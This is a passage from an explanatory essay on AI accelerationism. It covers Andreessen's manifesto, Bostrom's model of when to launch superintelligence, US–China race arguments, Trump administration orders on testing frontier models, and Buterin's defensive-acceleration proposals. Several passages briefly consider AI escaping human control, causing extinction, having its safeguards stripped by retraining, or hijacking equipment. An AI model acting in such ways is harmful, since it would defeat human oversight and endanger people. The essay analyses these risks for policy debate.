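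The early evidence is mixed. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that technological advances tend to create "a winner-takes-all type of environment", and that large firms also took the first gains from the railways and the dotcom boom. He said this happens initially, which fits Nordhaus's finding that the advantage wears off. *What AI is actually worth*, by the blogger stevenc81, compares survey estimates of AI's value to American consumers with the industry's US revenue. Consumers' gains were about eight times revenue in 2024 and about twice revenue in 2026. This suggests companies have become much better at charging for AI, but it doesn't contradict Nordhaus, who measured profit, because AI companies spend enormous sums to earn that revenue. The comparison also leaves out what business customers gain.

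Even if AI companies keep only 2 per cent of the value they create, that supports Andreessen's argument less than he thinks. If AI did most of the world's work, 2 per cent of its value would make a few companies richer and more powerful than any in history. The other 98 per cent might not reach everyone, because a cheaper service helps its customers but may ruin the people who used to provide it.

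Andreessen denies that AI will ruin workers as a group, and the history of the past two centuries has so far supported him. He argues that there is no fixed amount of work, since cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things, which other people must make. He also cites David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and let the secretary type, so even someone who is worse at everything has something to sell.

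Ricardo's principle shows that trade is worthwhile, but not that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If a machine can do the secretary's work for a few pence of electricity, nobody will pay the secretary much more than that. O'Neill and colleagues therefore argue that if AI could do most mental work, a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be needed. Andreessen replies that if machines did all existing work, prices would fall to almost nothing. This is less convincing for land and housing, because machines cannot easily make more of them. He also rejects a basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

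### Rules that protect incumbents

Andreessen suspects that many calls for AI rules come from companies that would profit from them. As Fortune (2023) explains, he compares these calls to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted the ban because it made them rich. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced this comparison in 1983 to explain why regulations so often have both a moral and a commercial lobby behind them. Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win, and the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. His June essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, ends with a plan that would not let big AI companies use claims about risk to set up a government-protected cartel.

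He had some reason for this fear. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, which would have raised costs for anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and Google's share of that market grew. Complying with a complicated law costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one. Andreessen's own example, the US banking reform of 2010, is weaker. He points out that the biggest banks have grown since then, but the reform was also meant to make them safer, and he doesn't discuss whether it did.

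Lawmakers can try to avoid the problem by exempting small firms. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test models costing more than $100 million to train. If safety rules mainly serve the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Andreessen's firm also opposed it, arguing that startups build on models that large companies publish and would suffer if the bill made those companies afraid to publish them. That worry about one clause of one law is reasonable, but it differs from the complaint about cartels and puts startups on the same side as the large companies.

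Andreessen extends his suspicion to researchers. He wrote that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". By that test he is one himself, since he makes money when AI companies grow. He was open about this, and ended the essay by saying that his firm, a16z, was thrilled to back as many AI engineers as it could. Two months after the manifesto, a16z led a large investment in Mistral, a French company known for publishing its models, which gave the firm a stake in openness as well as in speed. These interests are a good reason to check how he uses figures such as Nordhaus's, but they don't make his arguments wrong. He said himself that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

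### Central control and open models

Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks whoever sets the limits on its output will have extraordinary power. He bases this partly on social media, where, by his account, platforms began by removing material that nearly everyone rejects, and governments and campaigners then demanded ever wider restrictions. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He also argues that AI is only mathematics and code, so stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. Thiel has put the same fear in religious terms. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described an Antichrist who gains power by promising to save people from disasters, including any that AI might cause.

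Their remedy is to let AI spread. According to The Decoder, Andreessen's plan would allow open-source AI to proliferate without barriers. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or change the model. Because users have their own copies, a company can't cut off those it dislikes, and a government can't alter every copy at once. Rival firms and independent researchers can also inspect the model, which helps them find its faults.

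The main objection is that a developer cannot recall a published model. When an ordinary program is dangerous, its maker can send out a fix, but people who want the dangerous version of an open model can keep it. They can also remove its safeguards with further training. Andreessen replies that defenders will have the same tools as attackers. That may be enough in computer security, where a defender can repair a system within hours. It is less reassuring in biology, where designing a pathogen might take much less time than vaccinating a population.

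Openness is also less of a check on power than it seems, because only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models and everyone else depends on their willingness to publish. This concentration also undermines Andreessen's claim that only a world government could restrain AI. Governments could not stop people copying a finished model, but they could inspect a small number of very large data centres. Limited restrictions also do not always lead to broader ones. Many democracies have had laws against libel and fraud for generations without losing free speech.

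Supporters of openness can still fairly reply that the government monopoly on advanced AI that Verdon fears would also be irreversible. The best policy therefore depends on what the model can do. Publishing one that can write decent essays spreads power at little risk, but publishing one that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon would be reckless, however much one distrusts governments.

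### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die for want of AI is "a form of murder". Meyer (2023) asked in response, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, whether anyone wanted to slow down AI in medicine. The 2023 open letter had proposed a pause only on the most powerful general systems, so hospitals could still have improved software that reads scans. Accelerationists can reply that large general models are the most likely to discover new cures.

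Too much caution can kill. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's retreat from nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from fossil fuel pollution. Too little caution can also kill. Around 1960 an American drug regulator, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which injured some 10,000 babies in other countries. Examples like these don't settle how much caution is right.

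About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would put an end to death, so that delaying it by a year costs a full year of deaths. Extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8.2 billion = 0.73 percentage points

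A year of safety work would be worth it if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, but not if the risk fell only to 9.5 per cent. The reduction needed is proportional to the share of deaths AI can prevent. AI will not prevent them all, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
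|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points |

These deaths need not happen during the year of the delay. If a cure arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, the people who die are those it would have saved in 2040. The table also counts every life equally. If AI cured diseases but did not slow ageing, the people it saved would be mostly old and might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about forty in an extinction. Counting years of life instead of lives would then divide the thresholds by four. Giving any weight to future generations would lower them further.

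The calculation matters only if delay makes AI safer. A year's delay in which nobody learned anything about making AI safe would lead to deaths without reducing the risk, and advanced AI might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is close to zero also has little reason to be persuaded by the calculation, because delay could then reduce the risk only slightly.

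Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not alive, has no goals and is no more likely to wake up than a toaster. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it can still beat people. The worry is that a system could pursue an objective effectively and do great damage on the way, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder therefore depends on his being right about the risk. If a year's work could noticeably reduce even a modest chance of extinction, refusing to wait would lead to more deaths than waiting.

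### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of the argument from lost lives, although he warned about AI early on. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

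He first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have forty years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If success added only twenty years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

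Maximising average life expectancy can have grotesque results. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could also be read as the expected fraction of people who die at launch. On that reading, the simple model would justify a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity, because 1,400 years for each survivor averages out to 56 years across the whole population. Bostrom does not recommend this, and his later models make gambling less attractive by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life.

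His second model adds the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the number of years to wait. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance.
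- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards, which he sets at 1/1,400.

If the risk today is 20 per cent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of 3.2 years and a launch with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die in the meantime. The formula favours launching early when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little.

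The result depends heavily on the death rate, and Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is too high for a short wait. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The rates differ because he treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, when most people are young enough to have a low risk for decades. With the actual rate of about 0.73 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of nearly nine years and a launch risk of about 3 per cent. If the risk today were 5 per cent, it would be best to launch immediately at Bostrom's rate but to wait two and a half years at the actual rate. Bostrom is still right that people now alive would not want to wait forever, but they should be considerably more patient than his figures suggest.

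Bostrom also explicitly leaves out everyone who is not yet born, and he notes that his own earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile once future generations count. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would cite the paper as vague support for acceleration, despite its qualifications. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a better one. A further reply, on the forum's mirror site, GreaterWrong, was that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

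The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and thinks he may die in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65. The label fits only partly, because Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, with rapid progress for weeks or months and diminishing returns after a year or so. Many of his scenarios therefore favour a pause of months or a few years. An accelerationist who thinks that slowing down always does more harm than good could not accept this, and a cautious reader may doubt that competing companies would stop at the most profitable moment.

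Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, and several of them support Andreessen's side better than anything in the manifesto. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. If it exempts national security, the work may move into military programmes with less oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent, and enforcing it may require the kind of state Thiel fears.

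These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so such a pause would be short.

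## The argument from national competition

A country that pauses faces the same problem as a company that pauses. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China might end up with the most powerful AI. No other argument for speed has had as much influence on the US government, and it requires no belief in thermodynamics or free markets. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will lead economically and militarily.
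2. China will not slow down.
3. Regulation and a shortage of electricity and chips hold American companies back.
4. The US government should therefore clear the way for new models, chip factories and data centres.

Vice President JD Vance gave an early version of this argument in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips, and he repeated Andreessen's complaint that restrictions favour incumbents. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned about authoritarian regimes without naming China. Hodges (2025), in *Vance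 Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, pointed out that Vance did not dismiss all concerns about safety. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech in Thierer's terms, as a vision of permissionless innovation.

That July, the White House turned the argument into a programme in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a technology investor who served as "AI czar"; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They compared AI to the space race and wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They wanted fewer federal rules, quicker permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. They also wanted the government to study the security risks of the most capable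 AI models and enforce its chip export controls more strictly.

Sacks put the argument most bluntly. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury". He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. He also feared that "1,200 different AI laws" in the states could make America lose the race. State legislators introduced about that many AI bills in 2025, but only about one in eight became law.

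Reuters reported that Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science and technology council, which only makes recommendations. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month. In a farewell post quoted in ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026), he wrote that without Trump's leadership "we would not be leading in the AI race". But Vance had already called the United States the leader three weeks after Trump returned to office. The country had kept its lead under President Biden's 2023 order, which made the leading laboratories share safety test results with the government (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026), though it might have led by more without the order.

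### What a lead is worth

Many of the benefits that the Action Plan promises do not depend on the United States coming first in AI. A drug discovered in Shanghai would also cure people in Ohio. But one country's gain in military power is another's loss, and the same is true of the power to decide whose technology other countries build on.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also observed that slow adoption, rather than a lack of models, often holds AI back today, especially in large organisations and health care. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly concluded that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented them. If AI follows this pattern, getting hospitals and factories to use it matters more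 than having the best model a few months early. Deregulation may not be the best way to speed adoption, since the plan lists a lack of clear governance standards among the causes of slow adoption.

A short lead would matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly. The leader could then extend its lead and perhaps gain a military advantage that nobody could reverse. This possibility is the best reason to race, but anyone who takes it seriously also has to consider the chance of losing control of such a system.

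### Whether rivals have to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse when a country would do better to pause work on superintelligence than to race for it. In the model, a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone, while a country that pauses to put safety first causes none. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad the catastrophe would be.

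A simplified case shows the logic. Take two equally capable rivals, and let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it always wins. The average result for one country is then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **Country races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

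If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when 0.5 is greater than 0.85 − 0.15C, which requires C to be above about 2.3. If a catastrophe is less bad than that, both countries race. If it is worse, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, but neither gains by stopping alone, because a country whose rival is racing always does 0.425 better by racing. The outcome then depends on whether each country can be confident that the other has stopped.

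The full model also covers unequal rivals. In one case, the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, and the country behind uses the pause to overtake it. American officials fear that China would do this. In another case, the catastrophe would be so bad that pausing is each side's best choice, regardless of what the other does.

Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and their choice of 15 per cent helps that case. In the simplified game, lowering the risk to 5 per cent raises the threshold for C from 2.3 to 9, and lowering it to 1 per cent raises the threshold to 49. A government will race if it sees little danger, but may not if it thinks extinction is a real possibility. People who cite China to avoid arguing about the risks of AI have therefore left out the size of those risks,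 on which their conclusion depends.

Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Alibaba chief executive's announcement of a path to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, and the simplified game leads to the same conclusion. The objection does not count against a joint pause that both sides can verify.

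Inspectors could check the few data centres large enough to train frontier models, but would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm or a copied model on a hidden server. An agreement might therefore hold for the largest training runs for some years, but would become less reliable as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Rivals have made such agreements before. In 1967, while competing to reach the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

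It is uncertain whether China would accept inspectors, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in finding out. In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A treaty between two governments would not require such a body, but both would have to accept limits.

### How large the lead is

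American laboratories were still ahead in 2026, but it is hard to say by how much. In January Bove wrote that China was rapidly closing the gap, and that some Chinese models, most prominently those of the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek, matched or beat Western ones on certain reasoning tasks. But in August the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "a clear lead". Both could be right, since a model can do well on a few kinds of task and still be worse overall. Companies also keep some models to themselves, so outsiders cannot compare the best systems in each country.

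The larger the United States' lead over China, the longer it can delay without falling behind. A year-long American pause that China ignored would probably erase any lead shorter than a year. A few weeks of testing before each release would reduce the lead much less, because developers can work on the next model in the meantime.

The United States has a larger advantage in computing power, because Chinese manufacturers make far fewer advanced AI chips than the American company Nvidia sells. Chinese developers have still produced strong models, perhaps because they can learn from published research and from American models. The advantage may matter more for using models than for developing them, because a country with more chips can run more copies.

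Electricity is less of a problem for China, which builds power plants much faster than the United States does. American companies can buy the best chips but often wait years for a connection to the grid. The Action Plan's support for faster permits and more power plants therefore makes sense. But China is short of chips partly because of US export controls, so a government restriction on trade is one of the main protections for the American lead.

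The administration has not applied that restriction consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He might be right, but selling the chips is an odd policy for a government that says it must win a race in which computing power is its biggest advantage.

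### A larger state

Techno-libertarians want the state to leave AI developers alone, and parts of the Action Plan appeal to them. It would repeal rules and let developers decide whether to publish their models. But a government that treats AI as a national contest also has reasons to build and buy technology and to direct companies. The plan calls for public research computing, a rebuilt chip industry and high-security data centres for the military. It would also limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", which gives officials a say in what counts as bias.

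The government has gone further than the plan. It took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by June 2026 Trump was considering stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

Libertarians are divided over state AI laws. Some think free trade requires a single national market, because otherwise one large state can in effect write the rules for everyone. Others value the states as a check on Washington. As a compromise, the Action Plan proposed withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules while respecting states' right to pass "prudent laws".

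Five months later Trump took a harder line. The order he signed on 11 December 2025, published in the *Federal Register* as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins from a "race with adversaries for supremacy". A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so he used other means of pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal authority:

- He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
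- He told the commerce secretary to list the most onerous state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- He asked two federal regulators to consider whether their own rules could override state ones.
- He asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, most data centre matters or the states' own use of AI.

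Trump made three complaints about the states. One was that fifty sets of rules burden small companies, which is true, and it is the only one that has much to do with speed. The others were that states force developers to build ideological bias into their models and that they regulate business beyond their borders. His main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Such a law might make AI more expensive to use in hiring or lending, but it is hard to see how it would help China build a better frontier model.

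The order has had some effect. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law. That month two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, described in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. It would suspend certain state laws for a time and create national rules for AI, so companies would still be regulated, but under one set of rules.

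### Who decides when to release a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials began drafting an order that would let the government examine such models before their release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of invited technology executives, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others. The loudest objection, according to the legal publication Lawfare, was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump gave the same reason, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

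Twelve days later he signed a very similar order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The earlier draft allowed 90 days. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

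Commentators disagreed about what Trump's executive order on AI testing meant. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called it a "significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the order rules out compulsory licensing but sets up the kind of test a licensing system would need. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that the order was not a shift, because Trump has always preferred to govern by broad discretion.

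The next few weeks supported that last reading. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users, including Americans, until 1 July. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's letter "standardless" and said it rested on contested technical facts. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions.

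On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and Altman said publicly that the government had requested this. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, using the administration's own argument against it. The direct delays were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch after 12 days. Companies may lose more from not knowing what officials will object to next than from the delays themselves.

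In the August article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice, though no single one creates a licence, because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Other companies saw from the export controls on Anthropic what might happen if they refused a voluntary request. A president could secretly give early access to one political party and not the other, or hold back a company that competes with one his family had invested in.

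When Conner (2026) returned to the subject in Lawfare that October, the administration had completed its framework but would not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, he asked which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

The administration denies that it approves private companies' releases, as a White House official told CNBC in a report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is correct as a matter of law, but it is hard to believe as an account of June and July, when OpenAI held back a finished model at the government's request and launched it widely once the government agreed. Two cases in one month are a short record, though, and Conner's worst examples could happen but have not. If anything, "licensing" is too kind a word,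 because a company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the rules and appeal against a refusal.

The government's dispute with Anthropic had begun earlier, over a contract. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept any limits. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, as the podcaster Dwarkesh explains in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. A libertarian would say that Anthropic could refuse the terms and the Pentagon could then buy from another company. The designation went well beyond that, because it marked an American company as a danger to national security.

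Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since all of them shape how their models behave. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

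### Trump's changing statements

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as case-by-case interventions by a government that says AI should not be regulated. It was just as hard to find a consistent policy in Trump's remarks that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

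The two November statements are compatible, since a person can accept light safeguards and oppose heavy ones. They are harder to reconcile with the remark about a hoax, unless Trump meant only that extinction is a fantasy and that hackers and spies are real dangers. Mallaby offers a political explanation in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. American leaders want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these aims conflict. On this view, Trump's emphasis shifts to whichever aim seems most urgent.

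He said in May and again in November that America must not lose its lead. This argument favours speed only as long as controls appear to threaten that lead. In June his officials decided that the national interest required keeping Anthropic's models away from foreigners. Although it had promised to free AI companies, the administration took two of the world's most advanced models off the market.

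## Defensive acceleration and other qualified versions

Andreessen, Verdon and the Trump administration argue mainly about how fast AI should go. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also asks which technologies should go faster. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) came out a month after Andreessen's manifesto and agrees with much of it. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that both world wars look like dips on the chart, and Buterin thinks delaying technological progress by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies pursuing profit will not automatically choose those.

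Before publishing, he took comments from both sides, and he thanked Sriram Krishnan, later the White House's AI adviser, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also polled his followers on what to do with a technology too dangerous for everyone to have. Respondents on three platforms overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, no matter who would hold the monopoly. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that many people who distrust central power would accept slower progress to avoid it.

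### Choosing what to speed up

Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he lets the "d" stand for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential" too. He would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. They fall into four groups:

- Large-scale physical defence protects people from armies and disasters. A town with solar panels and batteries can keep its lights on after an attack on the grid.
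- Biological defence protects them from disease. Air filters work against any airborne virus, including one nobody has identified yet.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, someone can prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth.
- Information defence helps people judge what they read, even when they disagree about who is misleading whom. On X, a Community Note appears under a post only if users who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful.

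In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, most buildings already filter it out, and 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when a tester alerts them. Together, these measures end the outbreak. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5, then 60 per cent of people cutting their own spreading by 60 per cent would lower the number to 0.96, and the outbreak would shrink without a lockdown.

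He also favours defence for a political reason. He thinks people can govern themselves where they can easily defend themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attackers have the advantage, he expects fighting until the strongest party rules everyone.

Many technologies are hard to sort this way. Anthropic's Mythos finds weaknesses in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Who gets the model first matters most. Giving trusted defenders a few weeks' head start favours defence, but it also gives somebody the power to decide whom to trust, a decision US officials now help make. The two halves of d/acc can therefore conflict, and Buterin has no general rule for choosing between them.

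AI that acts by itself is an even harder case. Buterin wants developers to build tools that respond to a person's instructions, and later to connect people to machines ever more closely through brain-computer interfaces, until superintelligence combines human and machine. Companies have instead put much of their effort into autonomous agents. This supports his view that profit won't lead them to the safer design, but it also shows that an essay can do little to change what they build.

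### Liability and an emergency brake

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They said that vaccines and secure software take decades to build but superintelligence might be only six years away, so someone would have to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up good ones.

Buterin's answer in *d/acc: one year later* begins with legal liability. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months DeepSeek had trained a strong model for about $6 million. Liability for harm doesn't depend on such a threshold. Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI system does. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that offer or develop the system liable.

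Buterin also suggests the more unusual step of making owners liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment. A hospital or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers before an attack. This seems harsh on the victim of a crime, although insurers could spread the cost and insist on basic precautions. Liability doesn't deter armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. Governments also usually exempt them from safety rules.

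If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would carry a component that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not quietly exempt a favoured army or company. Laptops and phones would be unaffected.

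If developers' computing power had been growing fivefold a year, a cut of 90 per cent would return it to its level about 1.4 years earlier, and a cut of 99 per cent to its level about 2.9 years earlier. Developers would still know everything they had learned since, and Buterin expects that what needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. He therefore presents such a cut as a way to gain time to build defences.

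The proposal is in tension with his fear of central control. All three signatures are required, so any one body could stop industrial AI worldwide by refusing to sign. This would guard well against reckless development, but it would give three organisations a lot of power, and a refusal would also cut off hospitals that had come to rely on AI. Older chips without the component would keep running. Still, the proposal is less intrusive than the worldwide surveillance that accelerationists say a pause would require.

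Buterin still preferred this plan in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that Buterin worried limits aimed at large sites would hurt small, decentralised ones. By November, *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that he backed slowing the race to build data centres. He may not have changed his mind, since slowing the race is milder than halting it, but no effective accelerationist would support either.

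### Where Buterin and Verdon part

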